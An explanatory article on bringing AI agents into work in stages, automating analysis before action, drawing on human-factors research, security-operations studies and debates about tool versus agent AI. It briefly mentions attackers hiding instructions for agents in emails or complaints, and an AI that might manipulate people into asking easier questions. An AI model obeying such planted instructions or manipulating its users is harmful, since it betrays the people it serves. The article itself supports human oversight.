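# Automating analysis before action: how AI agents are given autonomy in stages

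## What it means to automate analysis before action

Automating analysis before action is a way of bringing AI agents into an organisation's work in stages. At first, an agent gathers and interprets information, while people still decide what to do and carry it out. If the agent's record justifies it, the organisation later lets the agent decide and act too, one kind of action at a time. The underlying ideas predate AI agents by decades and come from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. One of their starting points is a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles.

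An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and can use tools that change something outside itself. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents more broadly, as software built around one or more AI models that operates in an environment and takes actions there. Under that definition, fetching a web page counts as an action. A narrower definition of action works better for deciding what to hand over to an agent. In this narrower sense, an action is a step that changes something outside the agent, such as a payment, a message, a deletion or a prescription. Analysis is gathering and interpreting information without choosing or carrying out an action.

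### One alert, four functions

Company analysts handle security alerts every day. For example, a monitoring system might register a sign-in to an employee's account from a country where the employee has never worked. Someone collects the facts, such as earlier sign-ins, the laptop's logs and perhaps a travel booking, and works out what they mean, since a stolen password and a business trip can look alike at first. Someone then chooses a response, which might be to lock the account, force a new password or do nothing. Finally, someone carries out the response, in this case by locking the account.

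Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, named these four functions information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. In their model, designers can choose a different level of automation for each function in a system, from fully manual to fully automatic.

| Function | In the sign-in alert | Done by hand | Highly automated |
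|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Collecting sign-in records, device logs and travel bookings | The analyst runs each search | The agent picks the searches and runs them |
| Information analysis | Working out who signed in | The analyst reads the records and forms a view | The agent supplies an explanation with its evidence |
| Decision and action selection | Settling on a response | The analyst chooses | The agent chooses |
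| Action implementation | Locking the account | The analyst locks it | The agent locks it |

A company can therefore choose the last column for the first two rows and keep the other two manual. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed criteria for deciding whether it should. The primary criterion is how a given type and level of automation affects the performance of the people who work with it. The secondary criteria are how reliable the automation is and how serious its consequences are. They argue that choosing well matters because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". An analyst who no longer runs the searches has new things to coordinate, and may do the rest of the job better or worse than before.

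### The older ten-level scale

Earlier researchers, including Sheridan, had divided the work more coarsely. In 1951 Paul Fitts published a list of what people do better, such as judgement and inductive reasoning, and what machines do better, such as fast, precise, repetitive work. A designer who follows such a list assigns each job to either a person or a machine. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) described submersibles with cameras and mechanical arms, controlled partly by a computer and partly by a person at the surface. That choice made little sense for these machines, so the paper proposed a scale of levels between human and computer control.

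The condensed version of the scale that later researchers mostly use has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without asking. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person entirely.

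Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the scale was a reply to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, but guiding designers was never the purpose of the 1978 report.

The ten-level scale does not distinguish an agent that only analyzes from having no agent at all, because every level above the first describes how far the computer goes in choosing or carrying out an action. An agent that reads ten thousand log entries and correctly explains an odd sign-in, but proposes no response, is therefore at level 1. The four-function model describes the same agent as highly automated in acquisition and analysis and manual in the other two functions. The distinction matters for AI agents because a staged introduction begins with this arrangement.

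### The principle, stated exactly

Automating analysis before action means automating information acquisition and information analysis first for a given kind of work. Action selection is automated next, and action implementation after that, each only when evidence about the agent's performance on that kind of action warrants it.

Under this principle, agents take on analysis before action, and they take on an action only once there is enough evidence to justify handing it over. A company that lets its agent read logs in January and lock accounts in March, because March was the date in the project plan, has followed the order but ignored the condition. The principle doesn't guarantee that every action will eventually be handed over, since the evidence for some may never be sufficient and people will go on taking them.

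Elastic's *Incident response automation human approval gate*, engineering advice from a software vendor, applies the order to security incidents in four stages:

- The agent first searches logs and assembles context, while a person investigates and acts by hand. The evidence for moving on is that its searches find the right material.
- It then recommends one limited next step with its reasons, which a person carries out separately. The recommendations have to be accurate enough for quick review.
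- At the third stage the agent prepares the action and pauses until a person accepts or declines that exact proposal. The team measures the quality of approvals, whether the actions succeed and whether it can reverse them.
- Only then does the agent run the same action automatically, for one proven class of incident, while people review exceptions and a sample of the rest.

Each stage corresponds to an autonomy level, meaning how far an agent may go on a given kind of action before a person must decide. The level attaches to the kind of action and not to the agent as a whole, so one agent will usually have several. (Several competing scales of such levels exist, and they differ mainly in where they draw the lines.)

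Evidence about action selection is hard to collect because an agent confined to analysis never selects an action. The usual solution is shadow mode, in which the organisation runs the agent on live cases and records what it would have done, without carrying it out. In the sign-in example, the agent logs "lock the account" while an analyst handles the alert as usual, and somebody later compares the two. If the analyst does not see the agent's choice while working, it cannot influence the analyst's decision, so the comparison is cleaner than one based on recommendations.

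### Where analysis ends

Locking an account is clearly an action, but it is harder to say whether closing an alert as harmless, the most common decision in a security team, is analysis or action. A closed alert may get no further review, so wrongly labelling it "benign" can let an attack go ahead unseen, even though the labelling itself looks like interpretation.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, measured how often this happens. (A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that handles such alerts.) They replayed four days of recorded network data containing a multi-stage attack and gave agents 1,247 alerts to investigate, of which 225 belonged to the attack. They tested five common ways of organising an investigation, all with the same underlying model, and each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The investigation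 records show one way this happened. When an agent's searches returned nothing, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts concerned, although an empty result shows only that a particular search found nothing. The fault began in acquisition, but during analysis the agent took the empty result to mean that nothing was suspicious, and so it closed the alert.

The same researchers then built a system in which one agent challenges the proposed verdict and another judges it, with a higher standard of evidence for closing an alert than for passing it to a person. That system missed 3.1% of attack alerts, but it sent 18.4% of alerts to people, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the original five. These percentages should not be generalized far, since 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules about web-server errors. The distinction between analysis and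 action does apply more widely. A "benign" verdict is analysis when an analyst reads it but becomes an action when it takes the alert out of the queue, whatever the software calls it.

A prototype in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) automates only the analysis. Its agent decides whether to escalate or close each alert, but a control layer restricts it to read-only operations and logs every decision. In the survey's test, the agent judged all six made-up alerts correctly, which is very little evidence of reliability. The design is still a useful pattern because a wrong "close" remains an entry in a log until a person or another program acts on it.

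Broad read access can expose sensitive data, even though a wrong read changes nothing, according to Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix* (2026), a framework for recording what security agents may do. An organisation that begins with analysis still has to decide which data the agent can see.

### Two rules that resemble it

Much current guidance recommends starting with low-risk tasks. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) advises organisations to begin with workflows where errors have small consequences and people can reverse them. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released joint guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, this guidance also recommends deploying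 agents progressively, beginning with lower-risk tasks.

That rule sorts whole tasks by what could go wrong, whereas analysis-first divides the work inside each task. The two can lead to opposite decisions. During a serious break-in at a hospital, a team following only the low-risk rule would keep its agent out of the case, while one that automates analysis first might have the agent study the logs at once and leave every response to staff. For a trivial job, such as tagging duplicate tickets, the low-risk rule lets the agent do everything from the first day, before anyone has a record of how well it performs. Many organisations will want both rules. Analysis-first captures differences within a task that a single "low-risk" or "high-risk" label would hide. In Zeltser's example of an agent that removes phishing emails, the agent can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion may permanently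 destroy a legitimate message.

"Keep a human in the loop" is a looser rule, and people use the phrase for different arrangements. In Amazon Web Services' guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, it means that the agent pauses before a high-risk operation so that a person can review it. Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, use it for a level at which agents carry out defined security tasks alone and involve analysts only in exceptional cases. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard contains an older, related rule. Its chapter on *Automation* forbids systems that remove the user from command, on the grounds that the user is ultimately responsible and that automation can fail.

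All of these put a person somewhere in the process, but none fixes the order in which an agent takes over functions. A company could install an agent that, from its first day, chooses which accounts to lock and locks them whenever an analyst clicks "approve". The company would have a human in the loop, but it would also have automated selection and implementation without evidence that the agent does either well. Catching the agent's mistakes would then depend on how carefully the analyst reads before approving.

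### Capability, permission and trust

Discussions of whether an agent is "ready" tend not to distinguish between what it can do, what it is allowed to do and how much people trust it.

An agent's capability, meaning what tests or past work show it can do, does not determine how much autonomy it should have. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step, while a much weaker one can safely run unattended on a narrow, simple job. The World Economic Forum found that organisations understand what their agents can do but struggle to define what to authorise them to do.

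Zeltser divides an agent's permission into authority, which is the set of actions it may take, and autonomy, which is how independently it may take them. An agent may have the authority to delete emails but still need a person's approval for each deletion. A team can fix a problem by removing authority or by reducing autonomy, but it will find either hard to do if it has recorded only that "the agent handles phishing".

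Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Trust is an attitude, and reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Either can occur without the other, for instance when operators trust a system but have no time to switch it on.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. In practice, this means people rely on a system as much as its reliability on the task warrants. Overtrust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty automated navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

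Trust in an agent needs to be calibrated for each function separately, because an agent may be much better at one function than at another. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that distinguishes between the parts of a system. An analyst whose trust has low specificity reads a month of excellent explanations from an agent and concludes that it is also good at choosing which accounts to lock, which it may never have done. Automating analysis first makes this mistake easy, because the agent builds a long record on the first two functions before it has any record on the others.

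Trust can also change an agent's autonomy even when its permissions stay the same. If an analyst stops reading proposals before approving them, the agent is in effect acting alone, though its settings still require approval. Losing trust can also reduce an agent's autonomy. According to the aviation standard, users find it harder to regain trust after a failure than to form it initially, so a team may keep redoing an agent's work by hand long after the fault is fixed.

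## Why start with analysis: the evidence and the objections

Most of the experimental support for automating analysis before action comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey. They pooled the results of 18 experiments in which people did tasks such as air traffic control with automated help, to see what happened as the machine took over more of the work. The results favour automating analysis first, but the most striking figure comes from very little data, and researchers still disagree about whether the findings apply to experts. Some practical arguments for this order do not depend on these experiments.

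### The 2014 meta-analysis

Onnasch and colleagues ranked systems by their degree of automation. A system ranks higher if it automates later functions or does more within a function, so an aid that gives an aircraft a new altitude ranks above one that only highlights the aircraft. This method can't rank some pairs of systems, such as one that does a lot of analysis and one that does a little analysis and a little action selection. None of the 18 experiments compared such a pair.

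The researchers were looking for a trade-off called the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees that the higher they are, the farther they fall. More automation should help people more while it works but leave them worse off when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues illustrate this in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* with a navigation aid for surgeons. A more automated aid should make the surgeon faster and more accurate when it is right, but harm the surgeon's performance more when it is wrong.

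Few of the original studies had reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis used rank orders. Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the designs by degree of automation and then by how well people performed, and they gave two designs the same rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how far two rankings agree. To calculate it, take every possible pair of designs. A pair agrees if the more automated design also has the better performance, and disagrees if it has the worse. Without ties, the formula is:

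tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) ÷ all pairs

Tau is +1 if every increase in automation improves performance and −1 if every increase worsens it. Ties need a correction to the denominator. If two of three designs tie and the most automated one does worse, the corrected tau is −2/√6, or about −.82. Tau shows the direction and consistency of an effect but not its size, so a design that slows people by a second can get the same score as one that slows them by a minute.

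| What the experiments measured | Experiments with data | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation fails | 9 | −.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening in the system and what is likely to happen next. The averages are all in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but awareness fell with more automation in only five of the individual experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

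The most important finding for analysis-first came from a follow-up analysis of six of the experiments, which compared aids that support analysis with aids that also support action selection. The average tau was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that the harm is most likely when automation goes from supporting analysis to also supporting action selection. They reasoned that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, so someone who no longer chooses is less prepared when the automation fails. They advised keeping people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions where a poor takeover would have serious consequences.

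### Two experiments behind the −.90

The meta-analysis's table of results by experiment shows that only two of the six measured performance after a failure. Tau was −.816 in Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) and −1 in Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011). The average is −.908, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. Onnasch and Manzey worked on both experiments and the meta-analysis. That isn't improper, but it means the figure had no support from an independent group.

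Both experiments used students. Their results also conflict on the proposed explanation, since awareness fell with more automation in the 2012 experiment (tau −.71) but showed no effect in the 2011 one. After their main analysis, the researchers examined several factors, including the boundary between analysis and action, participants' experience, the number of tasks and the design of displays. Examining several factors makes it more likely that a pattern will appear by chance.

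The −.34 from nine experiments is therefore modest evidence that people recover less well from failures when the system is more automated. The sharp drop at the boundary is plausible but needed more testing.

### Do the results apply to experts?

The first sustained criticism came in 2018, when Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. Looking at those four separately, they found little sign of the trade-off. Airline pilots did better with more automation in one experiment, and military personnel did worse in another. Only one of the four, with professional air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure, and its tau was 0.

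Jamieson and Skraaning also doubted that ranking systems by level helps designers much. They cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration that found several airlines had written policies around a fixed hierarchy of automation levels and later revised them. Pilots select the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in different combinations, so no single level described what the aircraft was doing. The same problem arises with an AI agent that is allowed to lock accounts on its own but needs approval to delete email.

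*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reported a test with experts. Eight licensed crews worked in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room, where a computerised system helped them follow operating procedures. Each crew worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation. In each scenario the crew tested the plant's pressure relief valves, and one valve stuck open, which the crew could deal with by closing a separate block valve. Later disturbances made the stuck valve matter again, and the reactor eventually shut down automatically. The lumberjack effect predicts that crews with more automation would handle the fault worse and know less about what was happening. More automation had no detectable effect on the crews' performance or workload, and their measured awareness rose.

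Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 that the experiment was not a proper test, for five reasons:

- The valve failed, but the system helping the crews did not. An aid that keeps working during a plant fault might well help people manage the fault.
- The awareness questionnaire asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
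- The operators themselves reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased, which fits the lumberjack effect.
- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference in performance.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show whether a benefit in normal work came with a cost after failure.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the objection about sample size well by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. The larger analysis had a statistical power of .94, meaning a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size it assumed, and found no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). The lack of a measure of routine performance is harder to fix, because without one the experiment tests only half of the trade-off.

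The first objection led to a wider argument about what counts as a failure of automation. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) uses three aviation safety events to argue that researchers often define it too narrowly. In some accidents, an automatic system did what its designers intended but received false readings from a sensor. Under a broader definition, a stuck valve that stops an automated procedure is a realistic test. Fifteen commentaries followed, and even a critic who sided with Wickens and colleagues on their other four points accepted this one.

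The same critic argued that crews would no longer be surprised by a stuck valve after the first scenario, and that the awareness questionnaire came too late, after operators might have worked out what had happened. Some of the earlier experiments without students were also very small. In one, with six participants, people tended to be slower with more automation when it was unreliable, but the difference was not statistically significant. The critic also cited a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, 58% of which involved poor awareness. The list shows that the problem occurs among professionals, but not that more automation makes it more common, because it doesn't compare these flights with ones that used less automation.

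Jamieson and Skraaning replied that they had randomised the order of the conditions and that many crews never settled on the simple fix, so the scenarios remained difficult. They suggested that the operators' unfavourable ratings might have causes such as unfamiliarity with the new system. Another commentator thought those ratings deserved more weight, because experienced operators often know when a task is close to exceeding their capacity. The commentator also recommended Bayesian statistics, which, unlike an ordinary non-significant result, can measure how strongly data support the absence of an effect.

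The evidence therefore doesn't show whether more automation makes failures harder for experts to handle. The nuclear experiment is a good reason not to apply the −.90 figure to professional teams.

### A newer test at the boundary

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) compared analysis with action more directly. In the study, 204 students managed simulated air traffic and had to keep aircraft from coming too close together. For half the students, the software highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, including pairs that would pass safely, and the student decided whether to intervene. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts itself by moving one aircraft to a new altitude. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts.

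When the software missed a conflict, students who had worked with the action-taking version took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve it. The number of missed conflicts they resolved did not differ significantly. The delay supports the idea that people recover more slowly after a machine has been choosing and acting for them, and the sample is much larger than the nuclear study's. But the participants were again students, and the experiment did not measure awareness or routine conflict detection. The students who only had highlighting also raised more false alarms.

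A 12-second delay could matter a great deal to an air traffic controller, but it would matter much less to a security analyst unlocking an account that an agent had locked by mistake.

### From failed machines to wrong actions

In the experiments that measured recovery, the automation stopped working or missed something, and a person then had to do the task by hand. AI agents built on language models typically fail by taking a wrong action instead. In the sign-in example, the agent might lock out an employee who really is travelling and then mark the alert as resolved. Nobody would see a need to take over, because the work would look finished. The important questions are whether anyone notices, how long that takes and how hard the action is to undo. We can't answer them by measuring how fast people resume manual work.

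The results on situation awareness are more relevant, because the meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor awareness. A person who has lost track of a case is less likely to notice that an agent has misread it. But the awareness results were also less consistent, and we can't infer from them how often an analyst would catch a language model's mistake.

The recovery results apply most directly when a company has to switch an agent off because of an outage or a serious error by the agent. Analysts who haven't chosen a response for months must then do so again, possibly during an attack. The experiments lasted hours, so they can't show how much skill people lose over months.

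In *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026) regard it as an open question whether the lumberjack effect holds for generative AI. They point out that researchers found the classic effects in trained operators doing narrow tasks, while generative AI can perform all four functions at once for untrained people on almost any subject. By that reasoning, the old results should apply better to a trained security team with one well-defined job than to the general public using a chatbot.

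More autonomy may also change what goes wrong. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that as the automated management of AI infrastructure becomes more autonomous, the main source of failure shifts from the limits of human reaction to the accuracy of the system's model and the coordination between its parts. It therefore recommends putting work on checking the model against reality and deciding when to call a person ahead of more operator training. This is a design argument, not an experimental result, but it fits the sign-in example, since faster analysts would not help if the agent had the case wrong and nobody knew to look.

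### Practical arguments for the order

The simplest argument for starting with analysis is that people can catch an agent's errors before they take effect. A wrong explanation of a sign-in costs an analyst some time, whereas a wrongly locked account stops an employee from working. How much this protection is worth depends on the kind of action. Suppose that a share *e* of an agent's proposals is wrong, that a wrong action costs *H* and that reviewers catch a share *c* of the wrong proposals. If reviewing a proposal costs *R* in staff time and the delay costs *D* on average, review is worth having when:

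c × e × H > R + D

As an invented example, take an agent that is wrong in 2% of its proposals to lock an account, where each wrong lock costs $500. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors save an average of $8 per proposal. If each review takes $5 of an analyst's time and delay costs almost nothing, it is worth keeping. (The calculation leaves out the cost of good proposals that reviewers reject.)

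However, advice that people always follow has the same effect as an action. If the reviewers in the example become careless and catch only 20% of the errors, the saving falls to $2 and the company is paying for a check that does little. This is a realistic worry because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Even an agent that recommends nothing can have the same effect as one that acts. If company policy is to lock every compromised account, an agent that labels accounts "compromised" in practice determines which ones are locked. Starting with analysis prevents harm only as long as someone examines the agent's conclusions and is free to reject them.

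Starting with analysis also produces a record of the agent's decisions. If an agent proposes 500 responses, the company can score all of them without letting any affect a customer or an employee. But agreement is poor evidence if analysts accepted the proposals without thinking, because the record then reflects the analysts' habits as much as the agent's accuracy. Shadow mode avoids this problem, but it can't show what would have happened after the agent acted. If the agent would have locked an account and the analyst left it open, the company doesn't learn how the attacker would have responded to the lock or what the agent would have done then. The record is therefore better evidence about single decisions than about long tasks in which each step depends on the last.

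Automating analysis first also keeps a person accountable, which matters where a law or professional rule requires someone to answer for a decision. The aviation standard that forbids designers from removing users from command relies on the same idea. Accountability is only fair if that person can influence the result, and an analyst who must approve 200 proposals an hour has little control over the decisions they are responsible for. Some of the 2024 commentaries raised a similar concern, that lists of human errors could lead organisations to blame operators for problems that began in the design. A person who reads the evidence and chooses the response is much better placed to answer for it.

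### Where the order costs too much or protects too little

Analysis also has risks, since an agent can expose the data it reads, for instance in a report or in a search sent to an outside service. An attacker may also email instructions meant for the agent to follow. Removing the agent's power to act limits the damage they can do, but it doesn't protect the data.

Some threats also move too fast for people to review each response. If malicious software is encrypting a company's files at three in the morning, waiting ten minutes for approval could do far more damage than disconnecting the wrong laptop. In the inequality above, *D* becomes so large that review is no longer worthwhile. The company could test an agent on past attacks and then let it disconnect a single laptop, which staff can quickly reconnect, while people continue to decide everything else. The test is still necessary when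 speed matters, because the principle requires evidence for each particular action before the company automates it.

Simple, fixed actions are the clearest exception. A circuit breaker cuts the power when the current exceeds a limit, without first analyzing the fault. Automatic emergency braking is similar, although it needs more sophisticated sensing. In the nuclear experiment, the simulated reactor also shut down automatically, while the crew still had to work out what was wrong. In all these cases engineers automated an action and left most of the diagnosis to people, which is the reverse of analysis-first.

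These systems are acceptable because their conditions for acting are narrow and their response is fixed, so engineers can test them thoroughly in advance. They can still do harm, as when automatic braking causes a rear-end collision. Jamieson and Skraaning note that the car industry's standard scale of driving automation leaves out emergency braking, which suggests that even the scale's designers found such systems hard to rank by autonomy. An AI agent that uses a mixture of emails, logs and past incidents to decide when to cut the power is different. Its action may be as simple as the circuit breaker's, but its decision is more complex, so the argument for testing its analysis first still applies.

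### Keeping powerful AI to analysis

Some writers have proposed that the most powerful AI systems should never progress from analysis to action. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed an early version of this in a May 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky thought the institute had neglected the difference between AI that works as a tool and AI that works as an agent. Karnofsky's example of a tool, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person can but only displays the route and leaves the driving to the user.

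*Tools versus agents* quotes Karnofsky's definitions of tool and agent AIs. Both calculate which action would most increase some chosen quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action. A tool summarizes its calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate effects and other actions that would also score well. An AI asked to prevent human suffering might propose both killing everyone and curing all diseases. If it only reports its plans, a person can reject the first one.

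In terms of the four functions, Karnofsky's tool goes beyond analysis, because it also selects an action and leaves out only the implementation. It therefore has the same problem as advice that people always follow, in a more serious form. A driver can look at a route and see roughly where it goes, but a plan to cure every disease might involve thousands of steps that no reader can evaluate. The tool's safety then depends on whether its summary is accurate and mentions what matters. According to the forum entry *tool ai*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, replied that tool AI raised several of the same specification and safety problems as agents.

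In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern raises a different objection, which is that tools will face pressure to become agents. The pressure is partly economic. A system that must wait for a person to carry out its advice is slower than one that acts, so companies that keep to tools risk losing to competitors that use agents. The pressure is also technical, because a system that can choose which data to gather, which calculations to run and which software to use will often produce better analysis than one that only answers questions. If Gwern is right, strictly limiting an AI's actions also makes it worse at analysis. The essay also lists problems with an AI that only answers questions. For instance, such an AI might give answers that manipulate people into asking easier questions, and people can misuse it even when it works as intended.

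The economic argument has held up well, since companies now use AI agents to do work when they could have limited them to giving advice. But it is a prediction about incentives and doesn't show that tools are unsafe. Governments could in principle limit the most dangerous kinds of agents, or a company could accept slower work where mistakes would be very serious. The technical argument is harder to answer, because even research that changes nothing outside the system usually involves choosing what to look at next. This report's narrower definition of action allows that kind of choice. For example, an agent can decide which logs to search without being able to lock an account.

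In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler questioned the picture of advanced AI as a single mind pursuing its own goals. He proposed instead a collection of AI services that together could do everything a general intelligence could. Unlike Karnofsky's tool AI, which limits whether a system acts, Drexler's proposal allows services that act but limits what each one is for.

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that comes closer to pure analysis than Karnofsky's tool. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would include estimates of uncertainty, to reduce the risk of confident mistakes. The system would be designed to understand the world and would have no goals to pursue in it. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, the same year to develop the approach.

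One proposed use of the Scientist AI is to check what AI agents do. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and a separate rule would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. This would make analysis useful at speeds no human reviewer could match. But the analysis would then help decide what happens, as a "benign" verdict does when it removes an alert from the queue. If the estimate is too low, a harmful action gets through, and too strict a threshold stops useful work. The check's developers would need to test its estimates on the kinds of action it is meant to block.

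Gwern's objection also applies to a Scientist AI. Someone could ask it which step is most likely to achieve a goal, have ordinary software carry out that step, and then ask again with the new results. The combination would be an agent even if the Scientist AI had no goals. Keeping it to analysis would therefore require controlling the software around it and who can use it, as well as designing the model correctly.

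## Sorting an agent's actions and choosing where it starts

Autonomy levels are assigned by kind of action because no single level suits everything an agent does. A customer-service agent can look up an order and close a customer's account within the same minute. A level strict enough for closing accounts would require staff to approve every lookup, while one loose enough for lookups would let the agent close accounts unsupervised.

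Recorded agent runs give a rough idea of how much approval work separate levels save. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, replayed 1,209 ordinary runs containing 8,761 calls to software tools and counted how often different rules would have paused the agent to ask a person. Asking only before calls that change something would have paused it 1,895 times, about one call in five. All the runs used one older model, and no real person answered the requests, so the share will differ elsewhere.

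An agent's autonomy is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) judges a fully autonomous agent that only reads data to be lower-risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, though access to sensitive data can make the reading agent much riskier.

### Listing and rating the actions

The first step is to list everything the agent could do, which should be worked out from its tools and permissions because a description such as "handles refunds" leaves out whatever else its login allows. An action needs separate entries if its size or target changes the consequences, as with refunds of $20 and $5,000. Hsu and colleagues also want the list to state which actions the agent may not take. Software can treat anything missing from the list as forbidden or as needing approval.

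Tool developers' labels help, but a company shouldn't rely on them. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into reversibility ratings for 481 tools and compared them with their own draft ratings, which differed for 118 tools. Nobody has established which ratings were right, but a team using the labels would have set different approval rules for 61 of the tools than a team using the draft ratings.

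The next step is to ask four questions about each action:

- How much harm would a mistake do, and to whom?
- Can someone undo the action, how quickly and at what cost?
- How far would the effect spread before anyone noticed? An agent that sends 200 replies an hour with the same wrong sentence reaches 1,600 customers in an eight-hour shift.
- Can anyone check the result without relying on the agent? Staff can compare a refund with the order record, but there is no such record for whether an apology has the right tone.

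*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) uses a similar list and calls reversibility the most important criterion, because an error that can be undone does limited damage. The paper also considers whether a person has time to review the action and whether an attacker can influence the information behind it, for example by hiding instructions for the agent in a complaint.

An action's worst rating, not its average, should usually decide where the agent starts, because an action that is easy to check can still do ruinous and permanent damage. The main exception is an action with very little at stake. For example, a loss of two dollars doesn't need anyone's approval, even if it is irreversible.

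People will disagree about some ratings. When Sufi reviewed a sample of the tools that the researchers had already rated, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the old ones, and 67 were stricter. An AI had proposed most of the new ratings and Sufi is one of the paper's two authors, so the result doesn't show how often independent reviewers would agree. The reasons for the differences are more useful, and included different assumptions about whether outsiders might see the effect and who could carry out the recovery. A team can expose such assumptions by having two people rate the actions separately and write down their reasons.

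### What makes an action reversible

Waghmare and Sufi divide actions into five classes and suggest a default level of autonomy for each.

| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside the agent has changed | Act alone |
| Restorable | The agent can put back exactly what was there before | Act, then tell someone |
| Compensable | A further step reaches an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or act within an agreed budget |
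| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

An action is restorable only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. Deleting a public message, for example, doesn't undo its effect on people who have already read it. A complete log of what the agent did meets the first condition, but it doesn't give the agent permission to restore anything.

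Human approval doesn't make an action more reversible. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, one that depends on how the tool works and what a rollback requires in practice. If a manager approves a wire transfer to the wrong person, the money is as hard to recover as if the agent had sent it alone.

Sources disagree about whether having a backup should put a deletion in a milder class of action. Zeltser, whose Security Autonomy Matrix sorts actions by type, says it should not, because the deletion becomes permanent if the backup fails. Zeltser does accept that a team with a working backup may give the agent more autonomy over deletions, as long as its records still call them deletions. Waghmare and Sufi let a saved copy move an action into a milder class if the software confirms before each action that the copy exists. If the confirmation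 fails, the stricter class applies. Their rule is reasonable for a team that can automate this check, but Zeltser's is safer otherwise.

### What the main scales help a team decide

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* ranks agents by the user's role. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for single steps. A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback while the agent plans and works, but may be unable to take over directly. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency stop.

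The name "approver" can be misleading because it refers to the second-highest level of autonomy, while an agent that needs approval for every step is much closer to the operator level.

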